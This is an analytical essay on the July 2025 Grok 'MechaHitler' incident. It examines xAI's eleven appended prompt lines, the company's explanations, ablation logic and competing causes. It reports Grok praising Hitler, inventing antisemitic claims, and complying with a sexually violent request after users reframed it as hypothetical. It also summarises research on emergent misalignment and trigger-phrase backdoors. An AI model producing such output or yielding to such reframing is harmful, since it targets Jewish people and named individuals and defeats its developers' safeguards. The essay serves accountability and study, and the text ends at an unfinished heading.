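xAI gave no cause for the posts on the night of 8 July. The ban on hate speech in its notice was to work "before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter, a separate check that reads each finished answer and blocks the bad ones. thezvi wrote of the notice, "None of this works that way." When reporters for Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) asked xAI for comment that evening, they got no immediate reply.

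Musk's first comment, on Wednesday 9 July, was "Never a dull moment on this platform", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X's Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok*. Later that day he told a user that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially", and said xAI was dealing with it. His explanation put much of the blame on the people who had tagged the bot.

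Musk soon gave a more specific explanation. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes a later post in which he blamed "a system prompt regression". In software, a regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. By this account, users had still manipulated Grok, but a recent change to its instructions had made that possible.

*MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes from Musk's posts that xAI had found the cause by 10 July. That is plausible, but Musk's phrase "system prompt regression" could equally describe the public edit of 6 July, part of which xAI had already reversed.

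Outsiders still had little information about the cause. In *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, Harwell and Tiku listed the possible causes as of 11 July: the training material, the sources Grok consults when it answers, adjustments based on human feedback, and the written instructions.

### The statement of 12 July

xAI published its full explanation in the night of 11 to 12 July, as a series of posts on Grok's account. It turned the bot back on at the same time, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported. Almost everything else on that account is text the bot has generated, so it wasn't obvious who had written the explanation. Willison (2025) credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Maginative (2025) took it for an official statement by the company, and xAI's lawyer gave the same account a month later.

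xAI apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and named as the root cause "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". It called this independent of the language model. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the update had set off an "unintended action" that added a set of deprecated instructions to the bot's input. Programmers call code deprecated when they should no longer use it but nobody has removed it yet. So the instructions were already somewhere in xAI's software, and the update brought them back into use.

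In May xAI had blamed an unauthorised change by someone who bypassed its review. This time it did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. It attributed the "unintended action" to the change itself and mentioned no engineer, although the 80,000 Hours video describes an unnamed engineer performing the action.

xAI said the update was active for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off. It gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason, which partly echoes Musk's complaint about users. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) reprints a passage in which xAI also thanked users for helping "to identify the abuse of @grok functionality".

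The company added that the fault had not affected any other service using a Grok model. Early reports that Grok behaved normally in the private tab support this. If both services ran the same model, the difference in behavior must have come from the text the software gave it.

### The eleven appended lines

xAI published the appended instructions as six general lines followed by five under the heading "Formatting". The table gives them in that order, with short names in place of the full wording.

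| Line | What it asks of the model | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
| Related news | Mention any news, backstory or world event connected with the post, whether or not the user asked | No |
| Nothing obvious | Avoid plain statements and simple reactions | No |
| "Maximally based" | Seek the truth, joke where it suits, and be "based", internet slang for voicing unpopular opinions without apology | No |
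| Bluntness | Tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct" | Yes |
| Skepticism | Do not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media; hold to truth-seeking and neutrality | No |
| No promises | Do not offer to act for users, for example by writing a thread or changing their account | No |
| Tone | Understand the post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the answer | Yes |
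| Human reply | Answer as a person would, be engaging, and do not repeat what the post already contains | Yes |
| No links | Leave out links and citations | No |
| Guesses | Admit uncertainty when guessing, and give reasons | No |
| Same language | Answer in the language of the post | No |

Most of the instructions read like advice for making a dull bot livelier, and none of them mentions Jews, Hitler or race. The first two sentences of the skepticism line were already public, word for word, in the prompt that xAI published in May.

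A model does not always follow the lines in its input. Grok was supposed to admit when it was guessing, but it flatly told a user that the woman in the TikTok video was Cindy Steinberg. The line about related news does fit that answer well, because Grok brought up the Texas floods without being asked.

### How a hostile thread could produce a hostile reply

xAI said the instructions on bluntness, tone and replying like a human led the bot to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. xAI put particular weight on the tone instruction, which it said made the bot prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

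In that passage, xAI quoted the line as "follow the tone and context", but that wording does not appear in any of the eleven lines it listed. xAI may have paraphrased carelessly, or the software may have contained another version of the instruction.

When people are joking about a rained-off cricket match and one of them tags the bot to ask whether play will resume, the tone line gets it to join in the joke, which is presumably why someone wrote the line. But the line has no exception for threads full of slurs, where the model receives an instruction to match the tone along with a dozen examples of it.

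The model's training still makes refusals more likely. The instruction to reply like a human has the opposite effect, because a stock refusal is neither engaging nor much like what a person on X would write. The instruction to be blunt removes a reason for holding back, and it includes not being afraid to offend a certain kind of reader. No single instruction requires the bot to be hateful, but each makes a hostile next word somewhat more likely and the opening words of a refusal less likely. Once the bot has posted a hostile answer, it has a worse tone to match the next time someone tags it in that thread.

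This explanation fits the praise of Hitler under Andrew Torba's post quite well, since both the post and the question were already celebrating the bot's antisemitism. The answer to "Who is this lady?" is harder to explain, because nobody in that thread had yet mentioned Jews. But xAI said the update made the bot susceptible to "existing X user posts", which could include posts the bot found by searching.

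### What the ablations could find

xAI wrote that its staff had run "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". It didn't describe them further. In the simplest kind, they would have removed the eleven lines one at a time. If f(S) is the share of bad answers when the set of lines S is in the input, the effect of removing line i is

f(all eleven) − f(all eleven except i)

A large difference means that the line was necessary, given the ten others. A difference of zero is harder to interpret.

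An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a bot tested on a set of hostile threads gives bad answers 40% of the time with all eleven lines and 2% of the time with none. Suppose first that the bluntness, tone and human-reply lines do harm only when all three are present. Removing any one of them lowers the rate to 2%, while removing any of the other eight leaves it at 40%, so the tester finds the right three lines. But each appears to account for 38 percentage points, a total of 114 when the whole effect is only 38, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the harm each line caused. A tester who started with no lines and tried each one alone would see the rate stay at 2% and find none of the three.

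If instead the tone line and the human-reply line can each cause the full effect alone, all eleven removals leave the rate at 40%. To catch this, the tester has to remove lines two at a time, which takes 55 tests. If any of three lines would be enough, it takes removals of three at a time, of which there are 165. Covering every possible combination means testing

2¹¹ = 2,048

versions of the input, including the one with all the lines and the one with none.

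Grok also received the appended lines together with its regular prompt. Until late on 8 July, the public version of that prompt contained the new line about "politically incorrect" claims. Counting it as a twelfth line doubles the number of possible combinations to 4,096. xAI did not say whether its staff tested with that line in place.

Each version has to be tested repeatedly. If one answer in 260 is bad, as the lawmakers' count roughly implies, a tester needs about 780 answers per version to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one, or 1.6 million answers for all 2,048 versions. Testing on threads that have already produced bad answers takes far fewer. At a failure rate of 40%, six answers per version give the same chance, or 12,288 in total, which is about half an hour of the bot's traffic in late August. Measuring how far the rate falls takes more trials, but xAI could have run a thorough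 search. It is unknown whether it did.

The finding about three lines can be read in several ways. The bot may have gone wrong only because all three were present, or each line may have made its behavior a little worse. xAI deleted all three, so the repair didn't depend on the answer, but it would matter to anyone writing the next prompt. xAI could safely reuse the tone line alone if only the combination was dangerous, but not if that line was enough to cause the problem by itself.

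xAI published no failure rates, with or without the lines, and no number of trials. It did not release the test threads or define what it counted as an undesired response. Nor did it publish the code of the update or the complete input, so outsiders don't know where in the text the old lines appeared or which version of the model read them. It also left unexplained who had approved the update and why the deprecated instructions were still in the software. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* noted that xAI had no detailed documentation that would let outsiders see how it controls the model. Someone outside the company could try the eleven lines on a Grok model, but could not repeat xAI's own test.

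### Musk on "garbage" in the model

A few hours after the bot came back, Musk seemed to blame a different cause. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and its left-wing opposite, which he described with a string of insults. He said that several hours of work on the system prompt had not fixed this, because "too much garbage" was getting in through the foundation model. A foundation model is the trained network underneath a product. Musk expected the next one, V7, to be much better.

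xAI had just told the public that the cause was independent of the language model. The two claims are compatible if they answer different questions. xAI was explaining what had changed on 7 July, and Musk may have been explaining why the change had such ugly results. If training had left the model with a large stock of neo-Nazi phrases and a weak habit of refusing, a few lines about tone might be enough to bring the phrases out.

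Musk may not have been talking about the posts of 8 July, though. He was complaining that it was hard to steer Grok between two political extremes. The next day he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a "much smaller mountain" of the right-wing kind. By "garbage" he may have meant left-wing text at least as much as Nazi text. If so, his post does little to explain the antisemitism, but it does show that the owner of xAI was personally rewriting Grok's instructions in the same week that a set of instructions had caused a scandal.

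### The letter to Congress

Meanwhile, a group of House members led by Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer had sent Musk a letter, which Gottheimer's office announced on 11 July in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok AI* (2025). They asked what xAI had recently changed, why, and what in Grok's training, programming or data had led to the posts. They also asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in the training data and the weights.

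Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered in an August letter that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider's *Grok’s antisemitic rants the result of ‘unintended update’*. She repeated the explanation of 12 July and stated more firmly that the model itself had not changed. "No alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning were involved", she wrote, and she said the fault was confined to the software layer that connects the bot to X. Parameters are the model's weights, and fine-tuning is further training on selected examples.

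Even if Lim was right, this doesn't answer the lawmakers' last question, which was about what the weights already contained.

Lim's letter also differed slightly from the July statement. xAI had described an update with an unintended effect, while Lim described "an unintended update". Failing to foresee what a planned update would do would point to weak testing, whereas releasing one by accident would point to poor control over what reached the live service. Lim may simply have shortened the earlier account. She also described the instructions imprecisely, writing that they told the bot to "strictly" reflect a user's tone, although the published line doesn't contain that word.

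Suozzi told Jewish Insider that he was encouraged by such a thorough response, but warned that companies racing to build successful products had to be vigilant about bigoted outputs.

### The usual tests and the repairs

According to the July statement, xAI normally tests a new Grok model in two rounds before the bot uses it. In the first, it tests the model alone for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". In the second, it tests the model connected to the bot's software. This round includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and trials of the bot's system prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X", presumably simulated users of many kinds. Once the bot is running, technical staff monitor it with help from users' feedback.

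The second round is a product test, and a good one might have caught the fault if xAI had run it on the updated software. But xAI described both rounds as steps for a new model, and the 7 July update was a code change. xAI did say more generally that it tests "before releasing changes to @grok", and Lim wrote of "extensive evaluations" before any update. xAI has not said whether staff did not run the tests on this update or ran them and missed the problem.

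A former xAI employee told The Irish Times (2025) that staff were trying to push Grok towards a particular view "without sufficient safety testing", probably under pressure from Musk. This is one anonymous person's opinion, and it is more about the company's habits than this update. The same article recommends regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of cases after every code change to find answers that have got worse.

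xAI's first reported repair was to delete the appended lines. It also said it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Refactoring normally means reorganising code without changing what it does, so the phrase explains little about what the company had prevented. Staff then tested the whole service again, using simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad answers. This could show that the known cases no longer failed, though xAI gave no results, and threads of other kinds might still have caused trouble.

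The company said it had added new steps before each release and "observability systems", which record what software is doing so that staff can notice faults. In the letter, Lim also mentioned extra testing before release and said xAI was sharing data about the bot for the public to examine.

xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub. The Decoder found that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims, now on condition that the bot had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The edit of 6 July had told Grok to assume bias in subjective viewpoints from the media, and the new text added X users to that warning. The bot was also to avoid engaging directly with people it suspected of trying to manipulate or provoke it. If a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, or a format that forced one, it could now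 ignore the demand.

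## Does the explanation fit the evidence?

xAI's explanation makes two claims: that eleven old lines entered the @grok bot's input at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, and that these lines caused the posts. The first concerns the company's own servers, and nobody outside can check it directly. The second can be compared with what Grok wrote, when it wrote it and where.

Other explanations were already circulating. The eleven lines may have done so much harm only because xAI had edited the public prompt the day before. Users may have talked the bot into writing the posts, as Musk said. The tendency to write such posts may have been in the model's weights all along. Talia Ringer, a computer science professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the update behind the posts was likely a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which Musk planned to introduce that Wednesday night (Click2Houston,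 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update*, 2025).

Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Start of the trouble | Antisemitism nobody asked for | Other Grok products | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended lines alone | Sudden, at 11 PM on 7 July | Rare, unless the bot's searches turn up hostile posts | Normal | Stops once the lines are gone, even if the edit of 6 July stays |
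| Appended lines plus the public edit | Mild from 6 July, severe from 11 PM on 7 July | More common, because the edit removed warnings about posts on X | Mild trouble at most | Improves if xAI removes either |
| Manipulation by users | Follows the baiting | None | Users can bait these too | Continues while people keep trying |
| Tendencies in the weights | No sudden start | Possible at any time | Possible wherever the same model gets similar input | Can return under other instructions |
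| Early trial of Grok 4 | Sudden, when xAI swaps the model | Possible | Normal until Grok 4 reaches them | Probably needs retraining |

Unchanged weights can't explain a sudden start, so that explanation only works in combination with another.

### The first hours, in Poland

11 PM in California is 8 AM in Warsaw, so Polish users were among the first to use the altered bot in the daytime. 80,000 Hours compares the answers Grok gave them on two consecutive days. On Monday 7 July, Grok answered political questions factually and neutrally, and didn't react to provocation. On Tuesday morning, it replied to one user with an obscenity about the politician Roman Giertych, whom it called "a sly operator".

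The timing of the public edit makes this comparison useful. xAI posted it at 1:01 AM on Monday, Warsaw time. If the bot was already using the new wording, Monday's polite answers came from a bot whose instructions allowed it to be politically incorrect but didn't yet include the eleven lines, and something else changed overnight. The sample is tiny, and people making a video chose it. But these posts were public days before xAI named a time for the update, so they are some of the best outside support for its timeline.

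Manipulation by users explains this evidence poorly. X users had been trying to embarrass Grok for months, and there is no sign that Polish users' attempts became more effective between Monday and Tuesday.

The explanation fits better later in the day, when more users joined in. According to 80,000 Hours, the account that gave Grok the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had goaded into racism in 2016. Grok at first refused a request for sexually violent content about Will Stancil, then complied when users made it hypothetical. "Too compliant" fairly describes how Grok behaved on Tuesday, but it doesn't explain why Grok was so much more compliant than on Monday.

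### Replies from before the update

Grok's answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood is a problem for xAI's explanation, because Axios dates it to 5 July, before both the public edit and the update. The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reprints xAI's statement in full, and the statement doesn't mention this answer.

xAI could fairly reply that it had set out to explain the events of 8 July, and that the Hollywood answers were much milder. Grok was responding to leading questions, it attributed part of the claim to "critics", and it didn't recommend doing anything to anyone. That accounts for the difference in severity. But the idea that Jews use the film industry to subvert society is an old antisemitic one, and Grok was willing to repeat it before it had the eleven lines. The update may have made that willingness far worse, but it can't have created it.

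An earlier change in training might explain Grok's posts. Musk had announced an improved Grok on 4 July, and Wyatt Walls thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was fine-tuning the model. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) suggested in *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* that Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its own training data could explain the behavior.

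All of them gave their views before xAI published the eleven lines. The only new instructions they knew about were those in the public edit, which do look too mild to produce praise of Hitler. Their doubts are therefore stronger evidence against the public edit being the sole cause than against xAI's later account.

Lily Lim's statement to Congress that the update involved no change to the model doesn't rule out earlier training either. If xAI had deployed a retrained model on 4 July, her statement could still be true of an update made three days later. There is no direct evidence of such a model, and if there was one, it was still giving polite answers in Polish on Monday 7 July.

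### Antisemitism that Grok started

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. He wrote on Bluesky that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted posts in the thread, and that several users pushed back without success.

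His description matches the "Who is this lady?" exchange. 80,000 Hours presents the remark about the surname as a reply to Cindy Steinberg's own post, but the thread Mediaite reproduced began with a screenshot of a TikTok video. In both versions, no one had made an antisemitic remark before Grok did, so manipulation cannot be the whole explanation. Messing reached a similar view, telling Engadget that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" but that baiting didn't fully explain the posts.

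xAI's own explanation is harder to refute than Musk's, because it can cover posts that Grok found by searching. On this reading, Grok looked for the woman in the video, found far-right posts about Steinberg, and copied their manner along with their mistake.

This is probably xAI's best reply, but it fits poorly with the three lines that xAI blamed. The tone line told Grok to reflect the post it was answering, which was a short, neutral question. The line about related news seems more relevant, but xAI didn't blame it. The choice of test threads might explain why, since an ablation identifies the lines that matter for the cases tested. If most of those threads were full of slurs, the tone line would stand out, and a line that made the bot search for inflammatory material outside the thread might appear harmless.

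Johnston's point about pushback also casts doubt on the explanation, because a bot that matches the tone around it should have calmed down when people criticized it. Grok sometimes did, but CBS News found that it could admit its mistake about Steinberg and then bring her up again in the same conversation. xAI could answer that Grok was matching its own earlier posts, which were also part of the thread.

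New searches could have had the same effect. 80,000 Hours suggests a feedback loop, in which Grok's worst posts spread as screenshots, Grok searched for what people were discussing, and the results reinforced the role it was already playing. Early in the day Grok was inconsistent, praising Hitler when users baited it and calling him a genocidal monster when they followed up. A loop would help explain why Grok got worse and why Steinberg turned up in unrelated threads. Nobody has shown that the loop happened, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that outsiders don't know how Grok works internally.

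### Other products and the repair

The private Grok tab behaved normally, which fits xAI's explanation. If both services ran the same model, this is also evidence that the model's weights were not the sole cause. But the tab's normal behavior fits Ringer's explanation too, since a company trying out a new model might well start with one service.

The events of the following days make an early trial of Grok 4 less likely. If Grok 4 had written the posts, its general release on 9 July should have brought more of them. Grok 4 had failures of its own, but the reports describe nothing on the scale of 8 July. Ringer also expected a proper fix to require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". xAI had the bot running again a little over three days after switching it off, but it could have done some further training in that time, so the quick return is only weak evidence against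 a trial. An early trial would also make Lim's written answer to members of Congress false, whereas most of the other objections only make xAI's account incomplete. An early trial is unlikely, though xAI could have excluded it by naming the version of the model that was running.

It is difficult to learn much from the repair, because within a few days xAI removed both the "politically incorrect" line and the eleven appended lines, and reorganized the software. The bot's recovery therefore fits almost any explanation that involves instructions.

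On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt permitting politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok 4's prompt had also contained such a permission, while Grok 3's no longer did, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The flood of Nazi posts did not return with the permission, and it had not begun during the roughly 31 hours between the public edit and the update. So the "politically incorrect" line was probably not enough by itself to cause the flood, although the model and the safeguards may have been different by 15 July.

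Whether the eleven lines were enough by themselves is a separate matter. Let B(e, a) be the share of bad answers, where e is 1 if the public edit is in place and 0 if it isn't, and a does the same for the appended lines. The extra harm that comes from combining them is

B(1,1) − B(1,0) − B(0,1) + B(0,0)

The posts give a rough idea of three of these terms. B(0,0) is Grok in June, B(1,0) is Grok on 7 July and B(1,1) is Grok on 8 July. There is no public information about B(0,1), the appended lines without the edit. If B(0,1) were as high as B(1,1), the edit would have made no difference. If it were close to zero, the lines would have had little effect without the edit. xAI could have measured this, but its statement doesn't mention the public edit.

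The word "deprecated" suggests that the lines were once in use. If they had run in an earlier version of the bot without producing anything like the July posts, something else must have made them dangerous, such as a newer model or the loss of the warnings about posts on X. 80,000 Hours describes them as a shelved prompt that xAI never meant to release, in which case there would be no earlier record to compare with the July posts. xAI hasn't said which account is right.

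### The published prompt and the one in use

Willison found that the bluntness line was never in the prompts on GitHub, so anyone who read them during those 16 hours to find out why Grok was behaving strangely was reading the wrong text. Many people therefore focused on the "politically incorrect" line, which was new and visible. They could not see the eleven lines, which, by xAI's account, its own staff did not know about.

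xAI's statement isn't a perfect record of the working prompt either. It gives the bluntness line as "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" when naming the culprits. The difference hardly matters to the meaning, but it suggests that someone retyped or corrected at least one version. With the phrase "follow the tone and context", which is in none of the eleven lines, it makes two places where the quoted text doesn't match itself.

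In xAI's defense, a company can't publish a change it doesn't know it has made. xAI published the lines within four days and had no obvious reason to invent them, since they are embarrassing. But if xAI didn't know about the change, the GitHub page recorded the instructions it intended to give the bot. A record of the instructions the bot actually received would have to come from the running software.

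The same gap explains why the safeguards xAI promised in May did so little. Publishing the prompts couldn't help, for the reason just given. Compulsory review of prompt changes would have helped only if xAI counted changes to the software that adds text to the prompt. A reviewer might have seen a few altered lines of code, with no sign that they would bring back old instructions. To notice, the reviewer would have needed to see the complete input before and after the update.

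Monitoring had the best chance of limiting the damage, because someone could have found the Polish answers in time. If xAI had switched the bot off in response by noon in Warsaw, which was 3 AM in California, it would have been off about five hours before the Steinberg account began posting. 80,000 Hours dates those posts to 8 AM and says nobody at xAI realized anything was wrong until the morning. A team monitoring overnight in California would also need to notice swearing in Polish.

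### The New York Times's 41 questions

In the most systematic outside test of Grok's instructions, The New York Times used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, reporters added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, so they could recreate the bot's earlier behavior and compare the answers.

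FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the main result. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left.

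According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, Grok's answers became more conservative from May onwards, except immediately after the antisemitic posts, when an update moved them sharply to the left. They moved back within days. The gap between subjects also grew.

Grok's answers to the same question could change a lot. With the prompt of 16 May, it wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said the data linked the left to more violent incidents. On 8 July it called the number of genders "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and saying there were two.

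The totals alone are weak evidence. If exactly 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The division by subject is more convincing, since chance is unlikely to move answers on economic questions one way and answers on abortion the other. It also suggests that xAI had limited control, because an instruction to distrust the media doesn't push every answer in the direction its author would like.

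The test supports one part of xAI's explanation for the July posts, that instructions alone can substantially change Grok's answers. It can't show much more, because its questions were about policy and it didn't reproduce the hostile threads that xAI blamed. The historical prompts were also the publicly known ones, so a version labeled 6 July or 8 July would not include the eleven lines unless the reporters added them. The API also may not provide the same model as the bot.

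The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests most of the political slant came from the prompt. The test doesn't show how the same model would respond if it were given a thread full of slurs and told to join in.

### How instructions about tone can produce praise of Hitler

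Foulds and colleagues report that independent researchers got replies similar to those Grok gave in May by putting text before their questions that told the model to treat claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite "Kill the Boer". The wording was almost the same as the line that ExistentialEnso had proposed on GitHub. The experiment shows that a simple instruction was enough to produce such replies, but not that xAI's employee used those words.

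There seems to be no equivalent public reproduction for July, although xAI published the lines. Reproducing the July behavior would be a harder test, because the May instruction named its subject. The July lines described a manner of speaking, and the model had to infer a set of beliefs from it.

One way to understand this is to think of a model as able to imitate many kinds of writer, or personas. It has learned from text by encyclopedists, comedians and neo-Nazis, and its later training makes a polite assistant the most likely choice. The input then changes the odds. Roughly,

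p(answer | input) = sum over personas of p(persona | input) × p(answer | persona, input)

This is a simplification, because a network doesn't contain a list of characters, but it shows how harmless-looking instructions can combine to have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neo-Nazi persona has a probability of 0.1% in a certain thread under the normal prompt, and that the bluntness, tone and human-reply lines each multiply its odds by five, because each describes the way such people write on X a little better than it describes a polite assistant. Together they multiply the odds by 125, which raises the probability to about 11%. Removing any one of the three lowers it to 2.4%, so an ablation would identify all three as causes, even though none of them is an instruction to write anything hateful.

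The first words of an answer narrow what is likely to follow. Once Grok had written "and that surname?", the antisemitic meme was by far the most familiar way to continue. An ordinary assistant would have had no reason to mention the surname.

Controlled experiments give this picture some support. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity inside two small open models that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They compared each model's activity under system prompts that encouraged a trait with its activity under prompts that discouraged it, and took the difference as the direction for that trait. They then measured how far different prompts moved the model along that direction before it wrote its first word. This distance correlated with how strongly the trait appeared in the answer, with coefficients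 between 0.75 and 0.83. So a system prompt can put a model into a recognizable state before it answers, without changing its weights.

Most of that correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and the measurement was less reliable for picking out bad answers under a single prompt. Unlike xAI's lines, the encouraging prompts were also fairly open requests for the trait. Grok is also far larger than the two models in the experiment, which had seven and eight billion weights.

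*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, is closer to the July posts in content but less close in method. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In one answer, it named leading Nazis as the historical figures it would invite to dinner. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had therefore apparently learned something about the character of someone who writes insecure code for people who don't want it.

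In another version, the bad behavior appeared about half the time when the prompt contained a trigger phrase and almost never without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

This work changed the weights, which xAI says it did not do on 7 July. It could apply to Grok only if some earlier training, perhaps an attempt to make the model less "woke", had left a similar weakness, but that is speculation. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) left the weights alone and put the bad examples into the input instead. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time, and with 256 examples the rate was as high as 58%. A thread on X contains far fewer posts than that, but its posts may be openly hateful, and Grok had an instruction to reflect them.

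The experiments make the mechanism xAI described plausible, but they don't show that it caused the posts. They also fit an argument by Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about language models, that Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, but not that much more. Goedecke compares this with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI meant to be agreeable but that ended up endorsing users' delusions. If a model's traits are linked, a developer who asks for one may get others too. Goedecke's argument describes the result better than the decision, since xAI says nobody meant to use the eleven lines that day.

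### "Independent of the underlying language model"

xAI said the update was independent of the language model. As a statement about what changed on 7 July, this is probably correct. If W stands for the weights, the harm done by the update is

bad answers(new input, W) − bad answers(old input, W)

W is the same in both terms, so a change in W didn't cause the difference, but the size of the difference still depends on W. Another model given the same eleven lines in the same threads might have become only slightly ruder.

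The lines also didn't contain "88", the list of Jewish surnames or the case for camps, so Grok must have got these from its training or from text it had just read. Messing told Engadget that a model trained on such content may mimic the worst writers on the internet. He couldn't say whether Grok's training data had become more hateful over time, because outsiders don't know what is in it. Alex Mahadevan told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on posts from X.

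xAI's best answer would be that every large model has read Nazi propaganda, since it is all over the internet and in history books as well. That is true, but it moves the question to how easily a model starts writing propaganda of its own. Messing said he would try to prevent this in the later stage of training, or with a separate program that detects hate speech. If a system prompt was all that had been holding Grok back, he added, that "would be like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

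There are signs that instructions had only weak control over Grok. In February, according to 80,000 Hours, users still got Grok to suggest that Trump should die after xAI had added a line to stop it. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reports that the House members asked whether the weights or "inadequate post-training moderation" were to blame. Moderation of that kind helps shape the final weights, so either answer would place the cause in the model.

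A combination of causes therefore fits most of the evidence. The appended lines probably triggered the antisemitic posts in a model that was already too easy to push toward them, and users then made the problem worse. The public edit may have contributed, but on the available evidence it wasn't enough by itself. The early replies about Hollywood and the remark about the surname are the hardest facts to reconcile with xAI's version, and both are easier to explain if the model already had this weakness before 7 July.

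Someone could test this by giving the eleven lines and the same threads to the version of Grok that was running that night and to several other companies' models. If they all praised Hitler at similar rates, xAI would have a good case for blaming the instructions. If only Grok did, the main fault would be in its training.

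## July 2025 to August 2026: Grok's behaviour after the repair

xAI aimed its July repair at eleven old lines and the code that had put them in the @grok bot's input. By that standard it seems to have held, since reports from the next thirteen months describe no second flood of antisemitic posts. Grok went on giving embarrassing answers for other reasons, though, and the first of those reasons was the July posts themselves.

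### A surname from the web

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, without a model card and while the public bot was still off. Within days, people were asking the new model for its surname and getting "Hitler". On 15 July xAI explained these answers in a post that Willison (2025) reprinted. Grok has no surname, so the model looked for one on the internet, where its searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'".

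Grok's published posts fed back into its later answers through search. On 8 July the bot publicly called itself MechaHitler, users copied the posts, and newspapers put the name in headlines. A few days later, someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, and the model ran a search. The results repeatedly put "Grok" next to "MechaHitler" and offered no other surname, so the Nazi name became a likely answer. If the user then posted a screenshot, that added another page for the next search to find.

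Deleting the original posts, as xAI did, doesn't stop Grok from repeating a name from them, because copies remain elsewhere. Articles condemning the name keep it circulating as much as mockery does, because they usually have to print it. Grok also didn't need retraining to repeat it. According to xAI, the eleven lines never reached any service except the bot, yet the name turned up in the answers of a newly released model.

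Whether such a loop grows depends on how many new pages each existing page leads to. Call that number R:

R = searches that find the page × share of answers that repeat the name × new pages per repetition

As an example with invented figures, suppose a page turns up in 50 searches, the model repeats the name in 10 of its answers, and users publish screenshots of one in five of those. Each page then leads to R = 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 new pages. If an instruction prevents nine in ten searches, R falls to 0.2 and the loop dies out. But the old pages stay on the web, so a user who gets the model to search anyway can still get the old answer.

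xAI used an instruction of that kind. For questions about the model's own identity, behavior or preferences, the prompt now warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI may have added "even when asked" because users could get round the first version by requesting a search. Neither wording guarantees that the model will comply.

Following the instruction also leaves Grok 4 with no good way to answer someone who asks how Grok behaved on 8 July, because the model came out the day after the posts and could get information about them only from outside sources. Training text collected after July 2025 probably contains the meme many times, so later models that rely on their own knowledge could produce "MechaHitler" without any search. There is no evidence so far that this has happened.

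The decisive change was in the pages Grok 4's search found, because the same question on 7 July would have turned up no such meme. Grok 4 also had new weights, and xAI had built search more closely into it. Users found the fault, which a test before the launch could easily have missed because the pages that caused it had existed for only about a day.

### Looking up Musk's opinions

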